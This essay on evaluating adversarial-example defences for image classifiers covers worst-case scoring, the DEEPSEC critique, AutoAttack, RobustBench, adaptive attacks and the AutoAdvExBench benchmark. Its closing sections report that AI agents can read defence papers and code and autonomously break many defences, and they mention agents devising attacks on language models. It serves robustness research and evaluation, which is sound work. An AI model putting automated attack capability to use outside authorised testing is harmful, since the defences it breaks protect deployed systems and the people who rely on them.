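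The per-image worst case counts an image as robust only if every attack fails on it:

$$\text{worst case} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_j\, c_{ij}.$$

In an invented example with typical sample sizes, a defence keeps 90% accuracy under FGSM on 10,000 images and 40% under each of three slower attacks on 1,000 images.

| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | (9,000 + 400 + 400 + 400) / 13,000 | 78.5% |
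| Average | (90 + 40 + 40 + 40) / 4 | 52.5% |
| Lowest score | the smallest of 90, 40, 40 and 40 | 40% |
| Per-image worst case | needs the result for every image | at most 40% |

Pooling gives FGSM 77% of the weight only because it is fast. If the four samples are separate, the 95% margins are only ±0.6 points for the pooled score and ±1.3 for the average. Both scores are therefore precise, but they are far above the accuracy that would remain if an attacker could freely choose the method.

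Wang, Li and colleagues tested the collaborative multi-task defence on 10,000 FGSM images per dataset and, apparently, 1,000 for each of four other attacks. On MNIST, its accuracy would be 89.9% if all the images were pooled and 78.4% if the accuracies for the five attacks were averaged. Its lowest accuracy is 12.6%, under Carlini-Wagner, partly because of larger changes to the images. A reader given only the pooled accuracy or the average would not see this low score.

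Even the lowest score from any single attack can overstate robustness, because attacks may succeed on different images. Suppose three attacks run on the same ten images. One fools the model on images 1 to 4, another on images 3 to 6 and another on images 5 to 8. Each leaves six of the ten correct, so the average and the lowest score are both 60%. The model classifies only images 9 and 10 correctly under all three attacks, so its worst-case accuracy is 20%.

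### Why the worst case needs shared images

To compute the worst case, the tester must run every attack on the same seeds. If PGD ran on one set of 1,000 images and Carlini-Wagner on another, no image has a result for both, and the totals give only a range:

$$\max\Big(0,\; 1-\sum_j (1-p_j)\Big) \;\le\; \text{worst case} \;\le\; \min_j\, p_j.$$

Worst-case accuracy is highest when the attack that leaves the lowest accuracy succeeds on every image that any other attack succeeds on. It is lowest when the attacks overlap on as few images as possible. For two attacks that leave 70% and 60% accuracy, the worst case is between 30% and 60%.

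For the invented defence, the worst case could be anywhere from 0% to 40%. If the four attacks succeeded independently of one another, it would be $0.9 \times 0.4^3$, or 5.8%. Real attacks tend to succeed on the same vulnerable images, so the true figure would probably be well above that, but the tester can't know how far above without shared seeds. When one attack covers the full test set and the others cover 1,000 images, those 1,000 are enough if every attack uses the same ones.

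Shared seeds have a statistical advantage too. In the per-image worst case, each image has a single result, right or wrong, so the ordinary margin formula applies. The lowest of several separate scores is biased downward, because choosing it favours samples that scored low by chance. If 19 attacks each leave exactly 50% of all images correct, and the tester runs each on its own random 100 images, the lowest of the 19 scores will average about 41%, even though no single attack reduces accuracy over all images below 50%. With 1,000 images per attack, the lowest score will average about 47%.

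Comparing two defences by their worst cases requires running the same attacks on both, because each added attack can lower a defence's score but never raise it. The attacks must also all use the same norm and perturbation limit.

With a randomised defence, each attack on the list gives the attacker another try, so a long list of useless attacks could make the defence look fragile. To avoid this, the tester can classify each adversarial image many times and state how many tries the attacker gets.

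Every attack in DEEPSEC started from the same 1,000 seeds, so Ling and colleagues could have reported a per-image worst case for each norm and limit, even though they discarded some images. An image that LLC failed on would count as surviving LLC, and the score would still be an upper bound on robustness, though a looser one.

### When an average is defensible

An average over attacks makes sense if the attacker can't choose among them. Suppose a company knows that 80% of the hostile images it receives come from a tool its classifier resists 90% of the time, and the rest come from one it resists 40% of the time. The weighted average of 80% is then a fair estimate of the classifier's accuracy on those images. But if the attackers notice which tool works better and switch to it, accuracy could drop to 40%.

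Averaging suits accidental damage better than it suits attacks. Blur, sensor noise and bad lighting don't change in response to the defence, so an average result across them is informative if the weights match how often each occurs.

It is also safe to average repeated runs of one attack when the aim is to measure how much its result varies, for instance between random seeds. Someone ranking attacks may average over several models, as AttackBench does, because a tester choosing an attack for an unfamiliar model wants one that usually works. The separate scores still matter, since FAB failed almost completely on one model.

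To support a claim that a defence is secure, I would average scores only within one norm and perturbation limit, and report the individual scores and the worst case beside the average.

### Faulty attacks and limits that are too large

Some of the attacks in DEEPSEC were weaker than they should have been, so better counting alone would not have made its results reliable. Carlini checked four attacks and one defence and found at least one significant flaw in each. On MNIST, at an L∞ limit of 0.3, DEEPSEC reported a 30.4% success rate for FGSM on the undefended network, while Carlini's own version of FGSM reached 66% on the same network. JSMA's success rate rose from 76% to 95% when he used the official code. DEEPSEC listed BIM and PGD at 75.6% and 82.4%, but both had reached 100% in earlier research.

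These faults make the discarding worse because a weaker attack fools the undefended network on fewer seeds, which leaves a smaller and probably easier set of images to replay.

Carlini also ran DEEPSEC's FGSM code 16 times. The success rate averaged 32.7%, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. Drawing a new random 1,000 images for each run would produce a standard deviation of only about 1.5 points, so most of the variation must have another source. FGSM itself has no random step, which suggests that something in the surrounding code was random.

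With that much variation, two runs of the same attack could easily differ by 10 points, and about one pair in twenty would differ by more than 19. Ling and colleagues published no error bars, and Carlini concludes that many of the differences they report between attacks are not statistically significant. Random variation doesn't explain the weak FGSM score, though, because Carlini's 66% is almost five standard deviations above the average of the 16 runs.

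Several of the limits were also too large. Ling and colleagues used L∞ limits of 0.1 and 0.2 on CIFAR-10, about three and six times the customary value, and some of their tests went up to 0.6. At 0.6, an attacker can move any pixel value, whatever it was originally, to anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. The attacker can therefore replace the image with a low-contrast copy of a different one, and a classifier that gives the correct label for the new image has not made an error.

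In one MNIST result, an attacker is less likely to succeed at a limit of 0.6 than at the stricter limit of 0.2. Carlini attributes this to the use of FGSM, whose single step can overshoot. The anomaly would disappear if an image counted as a success at 0.6 whenever the attack had already fooled the model at a smaller limit.

A detector flags an image when its suspicion score passes a threshold, and a lower threshold catches more adversarial images but also flags more clean ones. For the three detectors, Ling and colleagues adjusted the threshold separately for each attack, aiming to keep the share of wrongly flagged clean images level. In Carlini's reading of the results, that share still varied from 1.5% to 9.0%. A real defender has to set the threshold before knowing which attack is coming, so averaging these detection rates over attacks relies on information the defender wouldn't have.

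### The dispute over replayed examples

The most serious objection is to the replaying itself. Ling and colleagues described their setting as white-box and non-adaptive, meaning that the attacker knows everything about the model but is unaware of the defence. Carlini (2019) answers in *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner* that their experiment is a transfer test, because no attack is run on a defended network. He compares it to testing existing malware on a computer that stores the bytes of a number in an unusual order. The malware would crash, but the computer's owner would be no safer from anyone who rewrote it.

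The DEEPSEC team replied that the paper states the non-adaptive setting at the start of its second section. They added that an adaptive attack depends on its designer's skill, and that nobody can prove a given one is the best. They also said that users can usually attack a defended network directly with DEEPSEC's code by swapping in the defended model's file.

No adaptive attack is provably the best, but the same is true of every attack in the platform. The lack of a provably best attack also doesn't explain why Ling and colleagues didn't run their unmodified PGD on each defended network. That would have taken more computing but no special skill, and they say the code already allowed it for most of the defences.

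Even a direct attack with standard settings would have been too weak to test some of the defences properly. Carlini notes that many of the defences block or mask the gradient, so a proper test would have had to adapt the attacks to each one, and he saw no easy way to repair the paper without that work. He asked the team at least to state the transfer setting in the abstract and beside every general conclusion, including the claim that all the defences are "more or less effective". By March 2019, before the DEEPSEC paper had been presented, a speaker at another security conference had quoted it as evidence that existing defences withstand white-box attacks.

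## Standard attack suites and attacks designed for one defence

DEEPSEC replayed stored examples and averaged the results, so a defence could score well without facing a strong attack run directly against it. A standard attack suite runs the same direct attacks, with the same settings, on every defence and reports the per-image worst case. Croce and Hein introduced the best-known suite, AutoAttack, in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. The tester supplies the model, the images and the limit ε, and has no attack settings to tune. Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defence, not as the strongest possible attack.

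### AutoAttack's four attacks

| Order | Attack | Goal | Budget per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AutoPGD with cross-entropy loss | Any wrong label within ε | 100 steps |
| 2 | AutoPGD with DLR loss | Each of nine wrong labels in turn | 9 × 100 steps |
| 3 | FAB | Smallest change to each of nine wrong labels | 9 × 100 steps |
| 4 | Square Attack | Any wrong label, without gradients | 5,000 queries |

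An image that survives all four attacks takes 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries, or roughly 8,800 passes through the network. This is more than four times AttackBench's limit.

AutoPGD is PGD with an automatic step size. Its first steps have size 2ε, enough to cross the whole permitted range. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the previous check raised the loss. It also halves it if the best loss hasn't improved since the previous check and that check left the step size unchanged. After each halving, it returns to the best point found so far, so the search gradually changes from broad to local.

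The second attack changes the loss because cross-entropy can fail on a very confident network. If the network gives the correct class a probability close to 1, the gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. A designer could cause this by multiplying all the class scores by 1,000, which changes no label and adds no robustness. The DLR (difference of logits ratio) loss cancels out any such multiplication. For a target class $t$ and true class $y$ it is

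$$\frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)}\big)}$$

where $z_t$ and $z_y$ are the raw scores of the two classes and $z_{(1)}$, $z_{(3)}$ and $z_{(4)}$ are the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest scores. Suppose the four highest scores are 9, 6, 4 and 2, the true class has 9 and the target has 6. The loss is then −3/6, or −0.5, and it is still −0.5 if every score is 1,000 times larger. It turns positive once the target overtakes the true class.

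On MNIST and CIFAR-10, a targeted attack can cover every wrong label with nine targets. Croce and Hein compared the targeted version with an untargeted one on 36 non-MNIST models. The targeted version left accuracy lower on 35 of them, by up to 12 points, but it had a slight advantage because it got nine runs per image and the untargeted version got five. On MNIST, the untargeted version usually did better.

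FAB is a minimum-distance attack, so AutoAttack counts it as successful only if the change it finds is within ε. Square Attack changes square patches of the image at random and keeps a change if it helps the attack. It needs no gradient, so a defence that spoils gradients doesn't stop it directly.

### Running later attacks only on the survivors

Each attack runs only on images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier ones. This saves a lot of computation without changing the score, because under the per-image worst case one successful attack is enough to mark an image as not robust. The order of the attacks affects only the amount of computation, so the gradient attack that needs the least goes first.

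If attack $j$ breaks a share $q_j$ of the images that reach it, robust accuracy on the full test set is

$$\text{clean accuracy} \times (1-q_1)(1-q_2)(1-q_3)(1-q_4).$$

The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues shows the saving. Its clean accuracy is 87.14%, and 44.75% of the images survive the first attack.

| Attack | Images attacked | Total work |
|---|---|---|
| AutoPGD, cross-entropy | 8,714 | 0.9 million steps |
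| AutoPGD, DLR | 4,475 | 4.0 million steps |
| FAB | at most 4,428 | 4.0 million steps |
| Square Attack | at most 4,428 | 22 million queries |

The total is about 8.9 million steps and 22 million queries. Running all four attacks on all 10,000 images would take 19 million steps and 50 million queries and give the same score. The tester can reduce the total further by dropping an image as soon as the attack succeeds for one of the nine targets. On an undefended network, the first attack might succeed on every image, and the test would then take under a million steps.

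The drawback is that a later attack is scored only on the images that reach it, not on the full set. Croce and Hein therefore also ran each attack separately to compare them. The table gives robust accuracy for five of the models they tested and the figure from each model's original paper.

| Model | AutoPGD, cross-entropy | AutoPGD, DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
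| CIFAR-10, PGD training | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% | 47.0% |
| CIFAR-10, bilateral adversarial training | 59.1% | 33.6% | 31.2% | 64.2% | 29.4% | 58.6% |
| CIFAR-10, a replacement for cross-entropy training | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 31.4% |
| CIFAR-10, k-winners-take-all | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 52.4% |
| MNIST, PGD training | 90.6% | 90.6% | 93.7% | 88.6% | 88.5% | 89.6% |

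With all four attacks, bilateral adversarial training scores almost 15 points below PGD training. With only the first attack, it would score 14 points above, and the comparison would look fair because both models faced the same images, limit and number of steps. Bilateral training's AutoAttack score is 1.8 points below its lowest score from any single attack, because the attacks succeed on partly different images.

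Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic models this way. AutoAttack gave a lower score than the original paper for 48 of them, by more than 10 points for 13 and more than 30 points for eight. For the remaining model, it came within 0.03 points of a result that had taken 180 restarts of 200 steps, or 36,000 gradients per image. Some of the original papers used only a subset of the test set, but sampling error can't explain gaps of 30 points.

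### RobustBench's rules and leading scores

Croce and colleagues built the RobustBench leaderboard on AutoAttack. The leaderboard covers CIFAR-10 and two other datasets, but not MNIST. Its maintainers run AutoAttack themselves instead of accepting the defence designers' figures. Each entry needs a public paper, and the designers must share the trained model with the maintainers but don't have to publish it. An entry without the model can appear temporarily, marked as unverified.

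RobustBench excludes three kinds of defence:

- classifiers whose gradient is generally zero, for example because they round their inputs;
- classifiers with any randomness, which leaves out diffusion purification;
- classifiers that run an optimisation loop on each image before labelling it.

Croce and colleagues argue that these kinds of defence usually make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust, and that no standard test works reliably on them. They offer to lift the exclusions if someone develops such a test. The exclusions make the ranking more trustworthy for the models in it, but the ranking can't be used to tell whether the best randomised defence would beat them all.

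The leaderboard has one column for the AutoAttack score and another for the lowest score from any valid attack. It also flags an entry if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the three gradient attacks have finished, since this suggests a faulty gradient.

The flag came from a single case, k-winners-take-all. This defence keeps only the largest activations in each layer, which makes the network's output jump when the image changes slightly. AttackBench's model C4 does the same. The defence's reported accuracy was 52.4%, which AutoAttack cut to 18.5%. Croce and colleagues then restarted Square Attack 30 times instead of running it once, and accuracy fell to 7.4%.

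By the same rule, AutoAttack would probably flag the MNIST model in the table above. Square Attack alone reduced its accuracy to 88.6%, two points lower than the best gradient attack did. Square Attack also produced the lowest or joint-lowest accuracy on all nine MNIST models that Croce and Hein tested. AutoAttack scores on MNIST therefore depend heavily on one run of one attack, and extra restarts could matter more there than on CIFAR-10.

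For ordinary adversarially trained networks, AutoAttack seems to find nearly all the adversarial examples that other known attacks find. The top CIFAR-10 entry in 2021 scored 66.58% under AutoAttack and 66.56% after its designers added another attack, a difference of two images in 10,000.

Late in 2020, the leading L∞ score on RobustBench was 65.87%. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, an outside list that dates its results to 2026, gives these leading scores for the same benchmark:

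| Model | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues (2023) | 71.1% |
| Wang and colleagues (2023) | 70.7% |
| Gowal and colleagues (2021) | 66.1% |

The list has only three entries, none newer than 2023, so the best score on the official leaderboard may be higher. All three models use WideResNet-70-16, a large network. The first two differ by 0.4 points on this test set, but that gap might not hold on new images.

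### When an attack is too slow for every survivor

Some attacks are too slow to run even on just the images that survive a standard suite. If 6,000 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images survive AutoAttack, an attack that takes two minutes per image would need more than eight days to process them. The tester can run it on a random sample of those images instead.

Let $S$ be the share of the full test set that survives the cheap attacks. The tester draws $m$ survivors at random, and the slow attack breaks a share $q$ of them. An image is robust to the whole set of attacks only if it is among the survivors and the slow attack would also fail on it, so the estimate is

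$$\text{robust accuracy} = S(1-q).$$

The cheap attacks ran on every image, so $S$ has no sampling error for this test set. All the uncertainty comes from $q$, whose standard error is $\sqrt{q(1-q)/m}$. Multiplying by $S$ gives the standard error of the estimate:

$$SE = S\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{m}}.$$

With $S$ = 60%, $q$ = 5% and $m$ = 1,000, robust accuracy is 0.60 × 0.95 = 57.0%. The standard error is 0.41 points, so the 95% margin is ±0.8 points. Drawing 1,000 images directly from the test set and running every attack on them would give a margin of about ±3.1 points.

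The gain is largest when the slow attack adds little. The rows below keep $S$ at 60% and $m$ at 1,000.

| Share of survivors broken | Robust accuracy | Two-stage margin | Margin from 1,000 images drawn directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 59.4% | ±0.4 points | ±3.0 points |
| 5% | 57.0% | ±0.8 | ±3.1 |
| 20% | 48.0% | ±1.5 | ±3.1 |
| 50% | 30.0% | ±1.9 | ±2.8 |

The direct sample also takes less compute, because only about 600 of its 1,000 images would survive the fast attacks and need the slow one. With 1,000 runs of the slow attack, the tester could draw about 1,667 images directly. At 57%, that sample would have a margin of ±2.4 points, still three times as wide as the two-stage margin.

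If the slow attack breaks none of the 1,000 survivors, the formula gives a margin of zero, which is too optimistic. The 3/n shortcut puts the highest plausible $q$ at 0.3%, so robust accuracy under these attacks is at least 59.8%.

For a claim about new images, $S$ is itself an estimate from 10,000 images, and its variance has to go back in:

$$SE = \sqrt{(1-q)^2\,\frac{S(1-S)}{10{,}000} + S^2\,\frac{q(1-q)}{m}}$$

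In the 57% example this widens the margin from ±0.8 to ±1.2 points.

The sample of survivors must be random, because taking the first 1,000 in the MNIST file would bring back the bias from the file's order. To compare two defences, the tester can shuffle the test set once and take each defence's first 1,000 survivors in that order, so that the two samples share many images.

A large $q$ suggests that the faster attacks don't suit the defence. If the slow attack breaks half of the images that survived AutoAttack, this is probably the case, and the tester should find out why before trying to narrow the margin.

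### What a fixed suite can miss

A fixed suite applies the same attacks to every defence, but those attacks can fail on one defence for reasons unrelated to robustness. FAB, for example, fooled the k-winners-take-all network on none of the images that the network had classified correctly. If AutoAttack had contained only FAB, that network would have scored 79.3%, far above the leading models of 2026.

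The same attacks can miss more adversarial examples on one defence than on another. Suppose defence A has a true accuracy of 45% under attack and defence B has 40%, but the suite measures 46% for A and 48% for B. B then ranks above A, even though B is less robust and both were tested under the same rules.

AutoAttack reduces this risk by combining four attacks that tend to fail in different ways. For each attack, Croce and Hein measured the largest gap on any model between it and the best of the four. The gap was 89 points for AutoPGD with cross-entropy, 70 for Square Attack, 59 for FAB and less than 12 for AutoPGD with the DLR loss. At least one attack worked well on every model they tried, though they measured this only against the other three. If all four fail on the same model, its score will be too high, and RobustBench won't flag it because Square Attack will have found nothing that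 the other attacks missed.

Because a public suite is fixed, designers can also tune a defence to it without meaning to. Someone who tries many versions of a defence and keeps the one with the best AutoAttack score may be selecting for AutoAttack's weaknesses. RobustBench accepts attacks from outside contributors partly for this reason.

### Thirteen defences under tailored attack

The alternative is an adaptive attack, which is designed for a specific defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues used adaptive attacks on thirteen defences published at three leading machine-learning conferences. They lowered the accuracy of every defence substantially below what its designers had claimed, and in most cases to that of a baseline model without the defence.

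Tramèr and colleagues picked defences that each illustrated a different idea, and kept only one when two seemed likely to fail in the same way. They report all the defences they first selected, so they didn't drop any that resisted their attacks. Breaking all thirteen is strong evidence that published evaluations were often inadequate, but it isn't an estimate of how many defences fail in general, since variants of ordinary adversarial training, the most reliable family, would mostly have counted as one idea.

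Nearly all of the thirteen papers had already included an adaptive attack. By Tramèr and colleagues' count, the share of defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Many designers, however, reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. A paper's claim to have tested against adaptive attacks is therefore weak assurance unless the paper also explains what the designers tried and why.

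The successful attacks were usually simpler than the ones in the original papers and needed no new techniques. Most of the effort went into reading the paper and the code, guessing which part of the defence was stopping attacks, and testing the guess. Tramèr and colleagues offered their code or adversarial examples to the designers of all thirteen defences. Twelve teams agreed that the attacks worked, and the thirteenth didn't reply.

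No single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences, so Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated. Croce and Hein's results weaken that conclusion a little, because AutoAttack also exposed the inflated claims of four of the same defences, without any tailoring:

| Defence | Originally reported | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | 52.4% | 18.5% |
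| Replacement for cross-entropy training | 31.4% | 0.0% |
| Ensemble diversity (ADP), ε = 0.02 | 30.4% | 0.0% |
| ME-Net | 40.8% | 18.2% |

ME-Net is randomised, so Croce and Hein averaged its gradients over 20 draws. They tested it on only 1,000 images because it is slow, while the other three scores cover the full test set. For these defences, a standard test without human insight would have shown that the claim was wrong. It would not necessarily have found the right figure, since the score for k-winners-take-all later dropped to 7.4%. AutoAttack looks only for wrong labels, so a detector that can reject an image needs a different test.

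### Unequal human effort

The argument against relying on adaptive attacks is that defences can't be tested equally when each faces an attack tailored to it. RobustBench's FAQ calls adaptive evaluations "very time-consuming" and says they "cannot be standardized". DEEPSEC's designers similarly replied that an adaptive attack depends on the skill of whoever designs it.

This affects rankings more than individual scores. Each successful attack is valid evidence about the defence it was made for, however much work it took. But in the example above, an expert who spends a month on B might lower its score from 48% to 41% and put the two defences in the right order. If the expert instead spends the month on A, A's score falls from 46% to 45%, and B, the worse defence, looks even further ahead. Experts tend to choose defences that are well known, easy to run or suspicious, so a defence can keep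 a high score because nobody has examined it closely.

An earlier leaderboard, RobustML, relied entirely on volunteers to test defences. It collected the claims made for each defence and any attacks that outsiders submitted, but ran no baseline attack of its own. According to Croce and colleagues, outsiders submitted evaluations too rarely for it to give a full picture of the field.

RobustBench's two columns are a reasonable compromise. One reports each model's accuracy under AutoAttack, the same test for all, and the other reports the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced. When models rank differently in the two columns, readers need to know how much effort went into attacking each one. RobustBench names the attack behind a lower score, but a model without a lower score may have faced many serious attacks beyond AutoAttack or none. Reports of failed attacks would help distinguish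 these cases, but researchers seldom publish them.

### AutoAdvExBench: AI agents as attackers

If a program could tailor attacks to each defence, every defence could get the same amount of tailoring. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measures how close AI agents are to doing this. An agent here is a language model that can read files, write and run code, and use the results to decide what to do next.

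The benchmark draws on a search of 612,495 papers, which was narrowed to 211 distinct image defences with public code. Most of the code could not be made to run within a few hours, often because it relied on outdated software, and 46 papers remained. These gave 51 real-world implementations, because some papers contain several defences or have several versions of the code. A second set contains 24 defences from an online course, whose instructors rewrote the code to make it easy to study.

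For each defence the agent can receive the paper, the code, a working version of the classifier, a perturbation limit and 1,000 images. It must return 1,000 altered images within the limit, which is 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Carlini, Rando and colleagues do not cap computing or the number of attempts, but they ask researchers to report both. An attack counts as successful if robust accuracy falls below half of clean accuracy.

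The March 2025 preprint of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The version published at the ICML conference that July added stronger models.

| Attacker | Course defences broken | Real-world defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

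(The preprint is inconsistent about Claude 3.5 Sonnet and also gives its real-world result as 9 of 51, or about 17%.)

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 did about equally well on the course defences, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real-world ones. Results on tidy course exercises are therefore a poor guide to how well an agent will break defences in research code. The real-world percentages are rough because they come from only 51 defences. A result of 37% has a 95% interval of about 25% to 51% as an estimate for similar defences.

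Many of the agents' failures, like FAB's failures on discontinuous networks, had little to do with robustness. In the preprint, no agent broke any of the 16 defences written in TensorFlow 1, an old software library, because the agents kept calling functions that it doesn't have. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 11 of the 51 defences, or 31% of the 35 that used other software.

The pass mark can also make an agent look weaker than it is. A defence that keeps more than half of its clean accuracy under every possible attack can't count as broken, so even a perfect agent might score well below 100%. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues has 87.1% clean accuracy and 44.0% under AutoAttack, just above half of its clean accuracy. An agent that matched AutoAttack on that model would fail by 0.5 points, which is well inside the ±3.1-point margin for 1,000 images. Carlini, Rando and colleagues recommend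 publishing the robust accuracy of every defence, sorted from lowest to highest, which avoids the arbitrary cut-off.

No results for 2026 agents seem to have appeared, and the public logs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, cover only agents from the preprint. Agents have improved much since mid-2025, so the table probably understates what current ones could do. Some evidence comes from related work on language models, where *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents devised attacks that beat more than 30 existing methods. It also argues that automated attack research should become the minimum standard for judging defences.

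### Could automation make the effort comparable?

A leaderboard could use automation to test every entry with the same agent, instructions and budget. In the preprint, attacks cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model, which is far less than paying an expert for a day. The agent's log would also record failed attempts, which human attackers rarely publish, and anyone can check a successful attack, however the agent made it.

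Equal spending wouldn't guarantee equally thorough attacks, though. An agent can spend its whole budget trying to get an old software library to work and barely test the defence. It might also attack older defences better because its training data included papers that break them. Carlini, Rando and colleagues found that giving their agents the relevant attack paper made no significant difference, but a more capable agent could make better use of it. A new defence would then look stronger only because nobody had published an attack on it yet.

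Reproducing the test could be difficult as well. The same agent may find an attack on one run and miss it on the next, and companies withdraw old models, so a score from 2025 may be impossible to repeat in 2027. Running the agent several times on each defence would help with the variation between runs. Keeping the successful images and the attack code would preserve the result, but it wouldn't allow a later defence to be given the same test. The maintainers would have to rerun old entries whenever they changed the agent, just as AttackBench recalculates its ranking when someone adds an attack.

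Designers could also run the agent in private and keep changing the defence until the agent failed. Fixed attack suites such as AutoAttack have the same problem, but an agent is harder to tune against because it can change its approach when the defence changes.

For now, an agent's successes are more useful than its failures, because they can go straight into a column like RobustBench's for the best known attack. A failure should be reported with the agent's log, since the agent may never have run a gradient attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real-world defences running in a form it could attack, and obtained a gradient for only 22 of those. It never ran a gradient attack on the other 29 of the 51, so they should count as untested.
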